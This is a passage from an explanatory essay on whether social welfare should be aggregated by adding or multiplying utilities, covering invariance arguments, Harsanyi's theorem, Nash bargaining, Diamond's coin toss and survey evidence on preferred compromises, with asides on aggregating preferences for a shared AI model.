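2. Double everything. Multiplicative invariance requires (2, −2w, 0, 0) to tie with the zeros as well.
3. Move 1 unit from the first person to the third, and w units from the fourth to the second. Both transfers help someone worse off and narrow a gap, so the result, (1, −w, 1, −w), ranks above the zeros.
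4. By anonymity, (0, 0, 1, −w) ties with (1, −w, 0, 0), and therefore with the zeros. By separability, giving the first two people 1 and −w instead of 0 and 0 makes no difference, so (1, −w, 1, −w) ties with the zeros too. This contradicts step 3.

The conflict arises because doubling concentrates the gains and losses on two people, whereas a prioritarian would rather spread them over four.

Nebel shows that if we avoid negative numbers by setting zero at the worst level anyone reaches in the available options, adding an option that nobody wants can change the decision. In his example, Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can either help both by 1 unit or help Bob alone by 3. With α at 1/2, the Atkinson rule ranks options by the sum of the square roots of the utilities, so helping both wins by 2 to 1.73. If we add an option that would make both of them 100 units worse off, the utilities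 become (101, 101) for helping both and (100, 103) for helping Bob alone, and helping Bob alone wins by 20.15 to 20.10.

The Kolm–Pollak rules avoid these problems because they work for positive and negative utilities and do not need a zero. Adler excluded them only because they violate multiplicative invariance. Nebel finds the prioritarian conditions more compelling than that requirement, and the exclusion is hard to justify without a further argument for multiplicative invariance.

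### Putting the scale into the rule

Morreau and Weymark's rules take as inputs both everyone's utility functions and the scales that give the utility numbers their meaning, which Sen's framework leaves out. The Pareto and independence conditions apply only while the scales stay fixed, and invariance applies only when the numbers and scales change together so that each new number means what the old one meant.

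Their example uses a rule that adds utilities if everyone reaches a minimum of 25 under both options, and otherwise compares the worst-off people. With utilities of (40, 70) for x and (50, 50) for y, x wins by 110 to 100. If everyone's well-being halves, the utilities become (20, 35) and (25, 25). Someone now falls below 25 under x, so the rule compares the worst-off and y wins by 25 to 20. Halving the unit of measurement then restores the original numbers and raises the minimum to 50, but y must still win because no one's well-being has changed. The same numbers now lead to a different choice, which Sen's independence condition forbids.

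If scales are included, we can choose any ranking that meets the other ethical conditions on one scale, and invariance only requires us to translate that ranking to the other scales. A common unit, anonymity and strong Pareto together no longer single out the sum rule. Nebel objects that this approach needs a different rule for each scale, when the aim was to find one rule for all of them. But the two approaches agree on every choice in the threshold examples, so the dispute is more about how to write a rule down than about what it should recommend.

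Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, goes further and removes the numbers, so that a rule ranks distributions of well-being itself. We state directly whether levels of well-being can be ordered, whether gains can be compared, and whether levels can be added. This makes the objection apply to scales without units too. A collector can insist on minerals above a certain hardness even though the hardness scale is only ordinal, and a rule can likewise refer to a particular level of well-being.

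A rule based on benchmark gains also avoids Sen's impossibility result for cardinal scales that cannot be compared between people. The rule specifies a benchmark gain for each person, divides the person's actual gain or loss by it, and adds the results. In the health department's case, moving from P to Q means the first group gains 50 and the other two lose 50 each. If every benchmark is 50, the total is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the rule ranks P above Q. If the first group's benchmark is 10 instead, the total is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, and the rule ranks Q above P. Measuring the first group's utilities in a unit a tenth of the size changes its gain to 500 and its benchmark to 100, so the ratio is still 5. The rule does not require the benchmarks to be equally good for the people concerned, and nobody is a dictator, but whoever sets the benchmarks decides how much each group counts.

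The theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers also changes in this framework. If only gains and losses are comparable between people, it makes no sense to say that two people have swapped levels of well-being, so the usual anonymity condition does not apply. Nebel replaces it with the condition that it does not matter who receives which gain or loss. Together with strong Pareto, this condition implies the sum rule without any invariance condition. Within this framework, a critic of utilitarianism who accepts strong Pareto must therefore reject Nebel's condition.

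### Can the stronger requirement be defended?

Nebel also sets out the best case for requiring a rule to ignore the units. If everyone's life were twice as good under every option, all the ratios between people and between options would stay the same, so it is unclear how anyone could detect the difference. If nobody could, a rule that depends on it might make the correct ranking unknowable. Some philosophers similarly say that a world in which everything had twice its actual mass would not be a different world at all.

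The argument about mass relies on known physical laws, which imply that the doubling would be undetectable. In ethics, the laws themselves are in dispute. Nebel suggests that our judgements about particular cases could be evidence both about the right rule and about how well off people are. Even if we could never detect a difference, it might still exist.

Nebel grants that a rule without special levels is simpler, and that dropping the invariance requirement lets in some absurd rules. One such rule picks an arbitrary set of numbers to represent each person's ordinal ranking and adds them up. Simplicity is a good reason to distrust a threshold that no one can explain, but it is a weaker objection than meaninglessness, which made invariance seem compulsory.

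Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, apply the objection beyond well-being. For example, a country's level of democracy depends on several things, such as turnout and civil liberties, which may be measured on different types of scale. An impossibility theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya seems to rule out any plausible overall ranking in such cases. Hedden and Nebel attribute this apparent impossibility to an overly restrictive view of how measurement limits aggregation.

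Engineers still use the older premise. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), on traffic control, measures each traveller's gain from a reservation cost and derives the Atkinson form from an invariance requirement. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) likewise derives the form of the welfare function from the comparisons that are possible between people. On Nebel's view, a planner could reasonably treat savings of two minutes differently from savings of an hour, even if the proportions between travellers were the same.

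### Which quantities does the rule trade off?

Dropping the stronger requirement does not show that we can add levels of well-being. Two objects at 2 °C do not have a combined temperature of 4 °C, although we can add the amounts by which each has warmed. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, points out that calling some level zero does not make levels addable, just as calling water's freezing point zero does not make it the absence of temperature. To add lengths, we lay rods end to end and measure the result. For well-being, we might join episodes within a life or imagine one person living several lives in sequence, but both depend on a controversial view of what makes a life good. If the group of people is fixed, a utilitarian can avoid the problem by adding only gains and losses.

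Even if some way of joining amounts of well-being works, addition is only one way to represent it. Suppose that joining amounts numbered 1 and 2 gives an amount numbered 3. If we relabeled each amount u as e^u, the same operation would become multiplication, because e^1 × e^2 = e^3. Nebel notes that classical utilitarianism would then rank outcomes by a product.

In a paper on extensive measurement, Nebel supposes that well-being can be joined in this way and that people's levels are comparable. Weak Pareto, anonymity and a suitable independence condition then yield classical utilitarianism if the collective ranking also satisfies the axioms that hold for lengths. The invariance properties follow from the structure of well-being, so Nebel does not need to assume them separately. Someone who favours the worse off can still reject the premise that the collective ranking satisfies those axioms.

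A more modest approach is to name a real good that can serve as the unit. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) counts utilities as comparable if there is a "virtual commodity" such that t extra units of it raise each person's utility by exactly t, whatever their starting point. Dollars saved can be the unit in the health department's case as long as the department counts every dollar equally. If it decides that a group's first dollars do more good than later ones, it needs a different unit.

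## What are the arguments for adding and for multiplying?

The best-known argument for adding is about risk, and the economist John Harsanyi published it in 1955. The best-known arguments for multiplying come from the theory of bargaining. Both sides start from von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the numbers that represent how a person ranks lotteries. (We can read the ranking either as what the person prefers, as Harsanyi did, or as what is better for the person.)

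### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- The collective ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- Strong Pareto holds for lotteries: if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good collectively, and if it is also better for someone, it is collectively better.

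The collective ranking therefore maximises the expected value of a weighted sum, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, with positive weights. Harsanyi's original version assumed only that two lotteries tie if they are equally good for each person, so the weights could be zero or negative.

*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof for two people that needs little mathematics. Ann's and Bob's utility scales each run from 0 for that person's worst outcome to 1 for their best. Let (a, b) be an outcome that gives Ann utility a and Bob utility b, and let V(a, b) be its collective utility, with V(0, 0) = 0.

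1. Compare two coin tosses. One yields (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The other yields (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. Either way, Ann has an even chance of a or 0 and Bob has an even chance of b or 0. By Pareto, the two tosses tie.
2. The collective ranking also maximises an expected utility, so the tie means that ½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b). Since V(0, 0) is 0, V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).
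3. For Ann, utility a for certain is exactly as good as her best outcome with probability a and her worst otherwise. Bob gets 0 in both cases, so by Pareto V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). In the same way, V(0, b) = b × V(0, 1).

Together these give V(a, b) = V(1, 0) × a + V(0, 1) × b, which is a weighted sum.

The argument depends mainly on its first step. The two tosses differ only in whether Ann and Bob are lucky together or at each other's expense, and Pareto prevents the collective ranking from taking that into account. Anyone who dislikes outcomes in which one person has everything and the other nothing will want to object to this step. The proof also assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi made this assumption explicit only in 1992. Other proofs don't need it, but without it more than one set of weights may fit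 the same collective ranking.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Ann's weight is V(1, 0), the collective value of giving Ann the best outcome and Bob the worst, and none of the premises fixes that value. In the health department's case, if each group's utility is the dollars saved, proposal P wins by 203 to 153 with equal weights, but proposal Q wins by 255 to 205 with weights of 3, 1 and 1. The two officials who use these different weights both satisfy all three premises.

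This freedom also lets Harsanyi avoid Sen's impossibility result. If we multiply Ann's numbers by ten, we can divide her weight by ten and keep the same ranking. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, calls the theorem a single-profile result, meaning it concerns one fixed set of individual preferences and doesn't require a rule that chooses weights for every other set.

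Equal weights need a further premise. Blackorby and colleagues derive them by requiring one welfarist rule for all profiles and adding anonymity. In a separate argument published in 1953, Harsanyi described an impartial observer who imagines having an equal chance of being anyone. In the health department's case, an observer who might belong to any of the three groups expects a utility of about 67.7 under P and 51 under Q, so chooses P. Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing their own place in society, but argued that they would guard against the worst case, which favours Q. In both arguments, the observer must compare being Ann with being Bob, and Ann's and Bob's own choices between lotteries don't provide that comparison.

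### Does the theorem concern well-being?

Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Classical utilitarians add up well-being, but a utility that represents choices under risk need not measure well-being. Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If Ann and Bob have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities total 4.47, compared with 3.16 if Ann has 10 and Bob has none. Total well-being is the same in both cases, yet adding utilities favours the equal split, as a prioritarian would.

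Weymark added that the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions only concern the order in which a person ranks lotteries. We could just as well represent Ann's and Bob's preferences by v = e^u. The collective ranking of outcomes that involve no risk would stay the same, but we would now describe it as ranking by the product of Ann's v and Bob's v. In Weymark's view, the form of the social welfare function has no ethical significance, because choosing von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers to represent preferences "is arbitrary".

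Harsanyi replied that a policymaker who accepted his premises would still be maximising a weighted sum of these utilities, and that refusing to call them welfare would be a "camouflage operation". Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that this doesn't answer Sen's question. But it does matter for choosing between adding and multiplying, because Harsanyi's premises rule out ranking outcomes by the product of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whatever those utilities measure.

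One way to close the gap is to argue that the right attitude to risk is neutral. On this view, which John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, one lottery is at least as good for someone as another if and only if it offers at least as much expected well-being. Utility must then be linear in well-being. Broome admits that this is implausible at first sight, because it makes an even chance of doubling or losing all one's well-being just as good as keeping it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer indirect support. If levels of well-being are comparable and it doesn't matter who has which level, Harsanyi's premises imply that everyone must have the same attitude to risk in well-being. Neutrality then looks like the least arbitrary attitude for everyone to share. This argument is suggestive at most, since a shared aversion to risk would also satisfy the premises.

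Greaves argues that the dispute is largely about words. Suppose someone asks whether a cubic box that is twice as big needs a door twice as wide. The answer depends on whether "twice as big" refers to the side, the face or the volume. Greaves thinks "well-being" was similarly indefinite before decision theory. People agreed well enough on which lives were better, but had not settled what made one gain twice as large as another. Harsanyi could therefore use lotteries as the measure and still be talking about well-being. On that measure, his theorem establishes weighted utilitarianism if its premises are true. But someone could instead measure well-being by how many years in one state are worth a year in another, and describe the same collective ranking as prioritarian.

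Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, suppose instead that well-being has its own measure and that a classical utilitarian ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being. They ask whether this utilitarian could also accept Harsanyi's premises. The utilitarian cannot if each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Ann and Bob are then each indifferent between 4 units of well-being for certain and an even chance of 16 or nothing, because both options have an expected utility of 2. Suppose a single coin toss gives 16 units to Ann on heads or to Bob on tails, and nothing to the other person. Each of them has an even chance of 16 or nothing, so Pareto requires society to be indifferent between this toss and giving each of them 4. But the toss always yields a total of 16 units and the certain option yields only 8, so the utilitarian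 must prefer the toss.

Fleurbaey and Mongin prove a general result: if the utilitarian's ranking can be extended to lotteries in line with Harsanyi's premises, each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility must equal their well-being, apart from the choice of unit and zero. Anyone else who accepts the premises must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being, though the weights may be unequal. The proof requires people's levels of well-being to vary somewhat independently of one another. Greaves objects that the argument presupposes the independent measure of well-being whose existence is in doubt. For someone who believes in such a measure, however, the result turns Sen's objection into a choice between accepting that utility under risk measures well-being and holding that utilitarians should reject one of Harsanyi's premises.

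### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond rejected the second premise in 1967. Suppose a government has a single dose of a medicine, which can't be split, and Ann and Bob have equal claims to it. The government can give it to Ann or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob, the independence condition implies that the toss is no better than either. But many people would toss the coin, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

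Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, show what the collective ranking can look like if we agree with Diamond. They keep strong Pareto and continuity but replace independence with two other conditions. The first is weaker than independence and requires that, when two options tie, a lottery giving them chances of 1/3 and 2/3 be as good as one with the chances reversed. The second contradicts independence. It requires that, when some people prefer one of the tied options and others prefer the other, an even chance of each be better than either. Under these conditions, the collective ranking must follow a quadratic function of people's expected utilities.

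With two people and positive utilities, the product of expected utilities is such a function. If the medicine raises a person's utility from 1 to 3, giving it to Ann yields a product of 3 × 1 = 3. The toss gives each person an expected utility of 2, which yields a product of 2 × 2 = 4. Diamond's objection to the sum rule therefore also supports multiplying, provided that we multiply expected utilities.

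A defender of Harsanyi can reply that unfair treatment is itself bad for Bob. An outcome in which Bob loses a toss then differs from one in which nobody gave him a chance, and independence no longer implies a tie. This reply keeps the premises, but it makes utilities depend on how the government decides as well as on who gets the medicine. Diamond also faces a practical difficulty, because once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, the government must again choose between giving her the medicine and tossing a coin. If a toss is always better, the government will never hand the medicine over. To avoid this, it has to count the earlier toss as having given Bob a chance, which is close to the defender's way of describing the outcomes.

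### Nash's bargaining axioms

Nash's argument for the product, from 1950, was about two people who can each refuse a deal. A bargaining problem consists of the pairs of utilities they can reach, including by lottery, and the pair they get without agreement. A solution picks one pair. Nash required four things of it:

- Efficiency: no other available pair is better for one person and at least as good for the other. Without this axiom, the solution could always be no agreement.
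- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both people gain equally. Without it, a weighted product, such as the square of Ann's gain times Bob's gain, would also qualify.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or zero of one person's utilities doesn't change the agreement. This excludes the sum rule.
- Independence of unused options: removing pairs that the solution did not pick, while leaving the no-agreement pair in place, doesn't change the agreement. Without this, we could instead give each person the same fraction of the most they could possibly gain.

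Suppose Ann and Bob can split $100 if they agree and get nothing otherwise. Ann's utility equals her dollars, and Bob's utility is the square root of his. The product of their utility gains is largest when Ann gets about $66.67 and Bob gets about $33.33.

To see why the axioms require this split, we can divide Ann's utilities by 66.67 and Bob's by 5.77, so that the split becomes (1, 1). On these scales, no division of the money, or lottery over divisions, gives them a total above 2. A larger problem that allowed every pair of gains with a total of 2 or less would be symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry would pick (1, 1). Removing the pairs that Ann and Bob can't reach leaves (1, 1) available, so independence of unused options keeps it as the solution. Scale invariance then lets us return to the original utilities.

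The sum rule gives Bob only 25 cents with the original utilities, but $25 if we multiply his utilities by ten. Nash's solution doesn't depend on that arbitrary choice of scale, but it gives Bob the smaller share only because his utility flattens as he gets richer, which makes him more cautious about gambling with money. This is a reasonable prediction, since a cautious bargainer may settle for less. *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization* (Nakayama, 1988) derives the solution from the decisions of two people who each maximise expected utility given their beliefs about what the other will do. But the claim that Bob ought to get less money needs some other defence.

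### From a bargain to a ranking

Nash's axioms pick one agreement and don't rank the alternatives. *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Kaneko and Nakamura, 1979) uses the product to rank outcomes for any number of people. It replaces Nash's no-agreement outcome with an assumed outcome called the origin, which is one of the worst states for everyone. Nobody can be worse off than at the origin, so the product never involves negative gains. Four conditions then lead to ranking outcomes by the product of people's gains over the origin.

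The first is the version of independence that fits Nash's rule, with the origin as the reference outcome. The ranking of any two options x and y can then depend only on the ratio of each person's gain under x to their gain under y.

The second condition, anonymity, determines how these ratios trade off. Suppose x gives Ann twice the gain that y does and gives Bob half. If we compare y with x instead, Ann's ratio is a half and Bob's is two. These are the same ratios with the names exchanged, so if x ranked above y, anonymity would require y to rank above x as well. The two must therefore tie, which means that doubling one person's gain exactly offsets halving another's.

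If an option leaves everyone above the origin, we can use such offsetting changes to even out the gains until they are all equal, without changing the option's rank or its product. Of two evened-out options, the one with the larger product is better for everybody, so it ranks higher by the Pareto principle. The same is then true of the original options. The remaining options leave someone exactly at the origin. Options very close to these have products close to zero, so by continuity the remaining options all tie at the bottom.

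### How the result depends on the zero

In *Bentham or Nash?*, Ng (1981) objects that under the product rule a barely perceptible change for someone who is very badly off can outweigh enormous changes for others. Suppose one person has a utility of 0.001 and three others have 1,000 each. A policy would raise the first person to 0.01 and cut each of the others to 500. The product rises from 1,000,000 to 1,250,000, so the rule favours the policy, even though the first person gains only 0.009 and the others lose a total of 1,500. Ng prefers an unweighted sum, accepts Harsanyi's argument for linearity, and rejects Diamond's counterexample.

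This result depends on where zero is set, so a defender of the rule could reply that it is set in the wrong place. If zero were one unit lower, the first person would go from 1.001 to 1.01, a rise of less than 1%, and the rule would reject the policy. Moulin's textbook chapter *Cardinal Welfarism* gives another example of how the choice of zero matters. Five people share an office and must choose one of six music programmes. Their utilities are 10, 6, 6, 5 and 3 if they like the programme, and 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0 if they don't. No programme suits both the first person and the fifth, so at least one of them always has a utility of zero, which makes every product zero.

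The table compares two of the programmes and shows what happens if we lower everyone's zero.

| People who like the programme | Sum | Product | Product, zero 1 lower | Product, zero 10 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 18 | 0 | 308 | 387,200 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 16 | 0 | 392 | 366,080 |

If the zero point is one unit lower, the product rule picks the programme that suits persons 2, 3 and 5 out of all six. If it is ten units lower, the rule picks two programmes that tie, one for persons 1 and 2 and one for persons 1 and 3. The sum rule picks the same two.

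This agreement arises because, when everyone is far above the zero, a small gain to one person multiplies the product by about one plus the gain divided by that person's distance from the zero. Adding these fractions across people gives nearly the same ranking as multiplying, so the product rule resembles a weighted sum in which each person's weight is one divided by their distance from the zero. In the health department's case, the product rule switches from Q to P once the zero is about $30 below no saving.

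Moulin describes the product rule as a sensible compromise between the sum rule and the egalitarian one. It is such a compromise only if the zero point of utility is set fairly high. If Kaneko and Nakamura's origin is as bad as everyone's death, nobody is near zero in ordinary choices, and Ng's example becomes a much weaker objection. But in those choices the rule also loses most of the extra weight it gives to the worse off. A defender therefore can't use a terrible origin to answer Ng and also recommend the rule for its fairness in setting medical fees.

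### Multiplying under risk

If we use the product rule when outcomes are uncertain, we also have to choose when to take expectations. We can multiply people's expected utilities, or multiply their utilities in each outcome and take the expected product. Although the order makes no difference when we add utilities, it can reverse the decision when we multiply them.

Suppose a safe plan gives Ann and Bob a utility of 4 each. Under a risky plan, a coin toss decides which of them gets 9 and which gets 1.

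| | Ann | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Risky plan, heads | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Risky plan, tails | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Risky plan, expected utilities | 5 | 5 | 25 |

A planner who maximises the expected product of utilities picks the safe plan, which scores 16, over the risky plan, which scores 9. Yet both Ann and Bob prefer the risky plan, which gives each of them an expected utility of 5 instead of 4. A planner who instead multiplies their expected utilities picks the risky plan, by 25 to 16. This respects their unanimous preference, but the planner knows before the coin is tossed that the safe plan will have the higher product afterwards, 16 to 9, whichever side comes up.

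Harsanyi's theorem shows that this dilemma is unavoidable. Maximising the expected product satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions at the collective level, so it must violate Pareto for lotteries. Multiplying expected utilities satisfies Pareto as long as everyone's expected utility is positive, so it must violate one of those conditions, in this case independence. The sum rule ranks the risky plan first by 10 to 8, both before and after the toss.

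The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to AI design. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI system should act on what people would want if they were better informed. The post warns that a system whose utility function includes a separate term for equality may make a choice that everyone opposes.

One commenter replied with a case that resembles Diamond's. One agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of getting its way. A system that gave everything to one agent would leave the other worse off than fighting, while a coin toss would give each a 50% chance. No weighted sum can rank the toss above both certain outcomes. Another participant suggested that the agents toss the coin first and then build a system that maximises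 the winner's utility. This system would be consistent, and both agents would expect to gain. But the first commenter pointed out that the agents would have to work out the fair compromise themselves before building it.

### What each side must accept

Someone who adds must accept that a loss of any size to one person, even the worst off, is justified if the weighted gains to others add up to slightly more. In the extreme case, a "utility monster", who gets far more utility from resources than anyone else, should receive nearly everything. The forum post replies that we can give the monster's utilities a small weight. Harsanyi's premises allow any positive weight, so choosing a small one requires a separate argument about how people's utilities compare. Someone who adds must also accept that a fair procedure has no value beyond what it contributes to people's utilities.

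Someone who multiplies doesn't need a common unit, but must accept that equal proportional changes in opposite directions cancel out, however different their sizes. Under risk, they must sometimes either overrule a unanimous preference or choose a plan that they will rank lower once the uncertainty ends. They must also justify their choice of zero, the outcome from which they measure each person's gains. In a negotiation, a natural choice is what happens without a deal. But a public authority, or a company training one model for millions of users, often chooses for people who have no say in whether there is a deal, so it needs another reason for its choice of zero.

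## Which compromises do people prefer?

A company training a shared model could ask people which compromises they find reasonable. In surveys, most people reject the sum rule's result when it leaves one group with almost nothing. These answers give the product rule only limited support, because they are also consistent with many other rules.

### Three groups and three proposals

The health department case comes from a survey in which Moore and colleagues compared the two rules directly. In each question, participants chose which of three proposals was the "best compromise" between three equal groups. The proposals offered cheaper medical visits, shorter waits for appointments, less travel time or more years of life. In the main set of questions, each proposal gave each group a gain of 1, 51 or 101 units. A second set used random gains between 1 and 101.

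Some participants saw only the text. Others also saw a bar chart whose area showed the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume showed the product, or both. Each of these four conditions produced 216 responses to scenarios in which the rules disagreed and 132 to scenarios in which they agreed. Someone guessing at random would match each rule a third of the time.

| Charts shown | Chose the product rule's proposal | Chose the sum rule's proposal | Chose neither | Chose the shared proposal when the rules agreed |
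|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) | 56 (42%) |
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) | 97 (73%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) | 85 (64%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) | 100 (76%) |

The product rule won easily in every condition, and by the widest margin with the area chart, which displays totals. The random scenarios, which participants saw without charts, showed the same trend.

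The answers given without charts are hard to interpret. When the rules agreed, only 42% of responses matched their choice, not far above chance. When the rules disagreed, more people chose the proposal that neither rule favours than the one the sum rule favours. Many participants may have struggled with nine numbers and looked for something simple, such as an equal split.

### Other rules that fit the same answers

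When each group gains 1, 51 or 101, the totals and the products rank two proposals in opposite orders only if the proposals are P (1, 101 and 101) and Q (51 each). Any of the groups can be the one that gains 1 in P.

The minimum rule also picks Q. Its tie-breaking version, leximin, ranks every combination of these three numbers in the same order as the product rule, and so does every rule in the α family with an α above about 0.47. A person who cares only about the worst-off and one who mildly dislikes inequality would therefore give identical answers to the main set of questions. The counts in the table suggest that most participants were above 0.47, but they can't show that anyone was at 1, the value for the product rule.

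The product rule and the minimum rule disagree in some of the random scenarios. For example, the minimum rule ranks gains of 12, 15 and 15 above gains of 10, 90 and 90, because the worst-off group gets 12 instead of 10. Moore and colleagues report that people strongly preferred the product rule's choice when the two rules disagreed. That counts against absolute priority for the worst-off, but such cases don't show whether people prefer the product rule to the sum rule when both rules make the same choice, as they do in this example.

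They also tested a sum rule with a penalty for inequality, which subtracts a multiple of the gaps between groups from the total. They varied the weight on the gaps from 0, which gives the plain sum rule, to 1, which ignores the total. Whenever this rule and the product rule disagreed, participants favoured the product rule's choice. But at weights of 0.2 and 0.3 the two rules never disagreed in the 28 scenarios examined, so the data fit a sum with a moderate penalty for inequality as well as they fit a product.

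The lowest possible gain also affects which option the product rule selects. Moore and colleagues set it at 1 because the product rule works poorly with smaller numbers. If every gain were 100 units larger, the product rule would select P instead of Q, and anyone who still chose Q would be following some other rule. The survey didn't include this choice, since its largest gain was 101.

The survey described gains to every group in the same units (dollars, days, minutes or years), so it supplied the common measure that preferences from different people lack. But a dollar saved is not a unit of well-being, so someone who adds up well-being could still choose Q if the first dollars saved do the most good. Moore and colleagues included waiting times and years of life so that the results wouldn't depend on money alone, but these gains may also matter less as they grow.

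The word "compromise" may have encouraged people to choose the middle option. The instructions in the version for language models went further, mentioning that several parties might have to accept slightly worse outcomes "in order to best balance the desires of the group". The participants were also unusual. All were US adults who had completed at least 10,000 tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and only 646 of the 3,239 people who took the chart-reading test passed it.

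### Judging gains in well-being

Asking about well-being itself is one way around the diminishing value of money. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, surveyed 2,068 UK adults about life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. They asked respondents to suppose that raising someone from 2 to 3 was worth 100, then to value each higher one-point step from 0 to 100. Under the sum rule, every step is worth the same. The table compares the median answers with what the sum rule and the product rule imply, taking 0 on the scale as the zero point.

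| Step in life satisfaction | Median answer | Sum rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100 (fixed) | 100 | 100 |
| 4 to 5 | 80 | 100 | 55 |
| 7 to 8 | 60 | 100 | 33 |
| 9 to 10 | 49 | 100 | 26 |

The median answers lie between adding and multiplying, and Layard and Oparina estimate an α of 0.48, about halfway between the two rules. With that α, Q narrowly wins when we compare the savings in the health department's case. The people who chose Q in the American survey may therefore be no more averse to inequality than the median British respondent.

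The estimate is less precise than its small standard error of 0.013 suggests. α was about −0.1 among the fifth of respondents who said the questions made no sense to them at all, and 0.61 among those who said the questions made complete sense. Layard and Oparina also assume that a point of life satisfaction means the same for everyone, though they concede such comparisons are "surely not perfect".

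The way researchers ask the question makes an even bigger difference. Layard and Oparina review studies of income, in which α is typically between 0.1 and 0.5 when people judge transfers from richer to poorer people. When people instead choose between whole societies with different average incomes and levels of inequality, the estimates run from 1 to over 3. Changing the question can thus move α by more than the distance between the sum rule and the product rule. (These figures combine aversion to inequality with the diminishing value of money, and economists often attribute all of the effect to money.)

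Choices involving gambles also imply a higher priority for people with low life satisfaction. In a 2026 study by Cooper and colleagues, 300 UK adults chose between a certain level of life satisfaction and a lottery over a higher and a lower one. If raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, their choices imply that raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and 12, depending on how the researchers combine the answers. The corresponding figure from Layard and Oparina's survey is above 50. A dislike of gambling with one's own life could explain some of this difference.

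People also disagree about the rule itself, which medians don't show. *Labor Market Returns to Education and Intra-family Educational Inequality* (2026) estimates α-like values for 246 parents who allocated tokens between two children. Thirty-one parents (12.6%) followed the minimum rule, and 26 (10.6%) followed the sum rule, trading the children's payoffs one for one. The rest were in between. Even the parents who maximised the total often chose the most equal option when several had the same total. A developer who wants to adopt the public's rule would first have to combine people's conflicting views about rules.

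### Fairness after bargaining

People who bargain for themselves may behave differently from people who judge a case from outside. Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, had students at the University of Michigan repeatedly divide tickets for a $10 lottery. Two players each made a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands were compatible, both players got what they asked for, and otherwise both got nothing. The possible divisions were lopsided, so four well-known solutions recommended different outcomes:

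| Solution | Tickets for player 1 | Tickets for player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains (also the minimum rule's choice) | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky: each gets the same fraction of their maximum | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Nash (product rule) | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| Utilitarian (sum rule) | 9.9 | 2.1 |

Each group first played ten practice games against computer opponents that steered it towards one of the four solutions. Its members then played forty games against one another. The sum rule's division was the hardest to establish. Groups that started near it soon moved away, as did groups that started near equal gains, and play settled in a region around the Nash solution. Players kept switching roles, so everyone would have earned more on average at the sum rule's division (6 tickets a game) than at the Nash solution (5.65).

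The experiment by Binmore and colleagues is good evidence about how self-interested people bargain, but it doesn't show that people endorse the product rule as a standard of fairness. Participants couldn't be sure that demands near the limit would succeed, and the theory predicts that self-interested players in this situation will end up close to the Nash solution. Only 35% of the 252 participants said that people ought to "play fair" in such a situation, while the rest considered it acceptable to use their bargaining power.

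Afterwards, participants said which division was fair. The median answer in each group closely followed the division that group had reached. If people come to regard familiar arrangements as fair, their intuitions may partly reflect the rules they already live under, and would then be a weaker reason for choosing a new rule.

### How often the choice matters

Developers could ignore the choice between adding and multiplying utilities if the two nearly always gave the same result, so Moore and colleagues counted the disagreements in their own scenarios and in three existing datasets. The datasets are Value Kaleidoscope, which lists the values for and against an action; NLPositionality, which collects moral ratings from different demographic groups; and the Moral Machine experiment, which collected judgments from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare.

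| Cases | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of 1, 51 or 101 | 162 of 19,657 | 0.82% |
| Random gains from 1 to 101 | 172,144 of 999,901 | 17% |
| Value Kaleidoscope | 1,521 of 98,694 | 15% as reported, but 1.5% from the counts |
| NLPositionality | 3 of 291 | 1.0% |
| Moral Machine | 89 of 12,600 | 0.7% |

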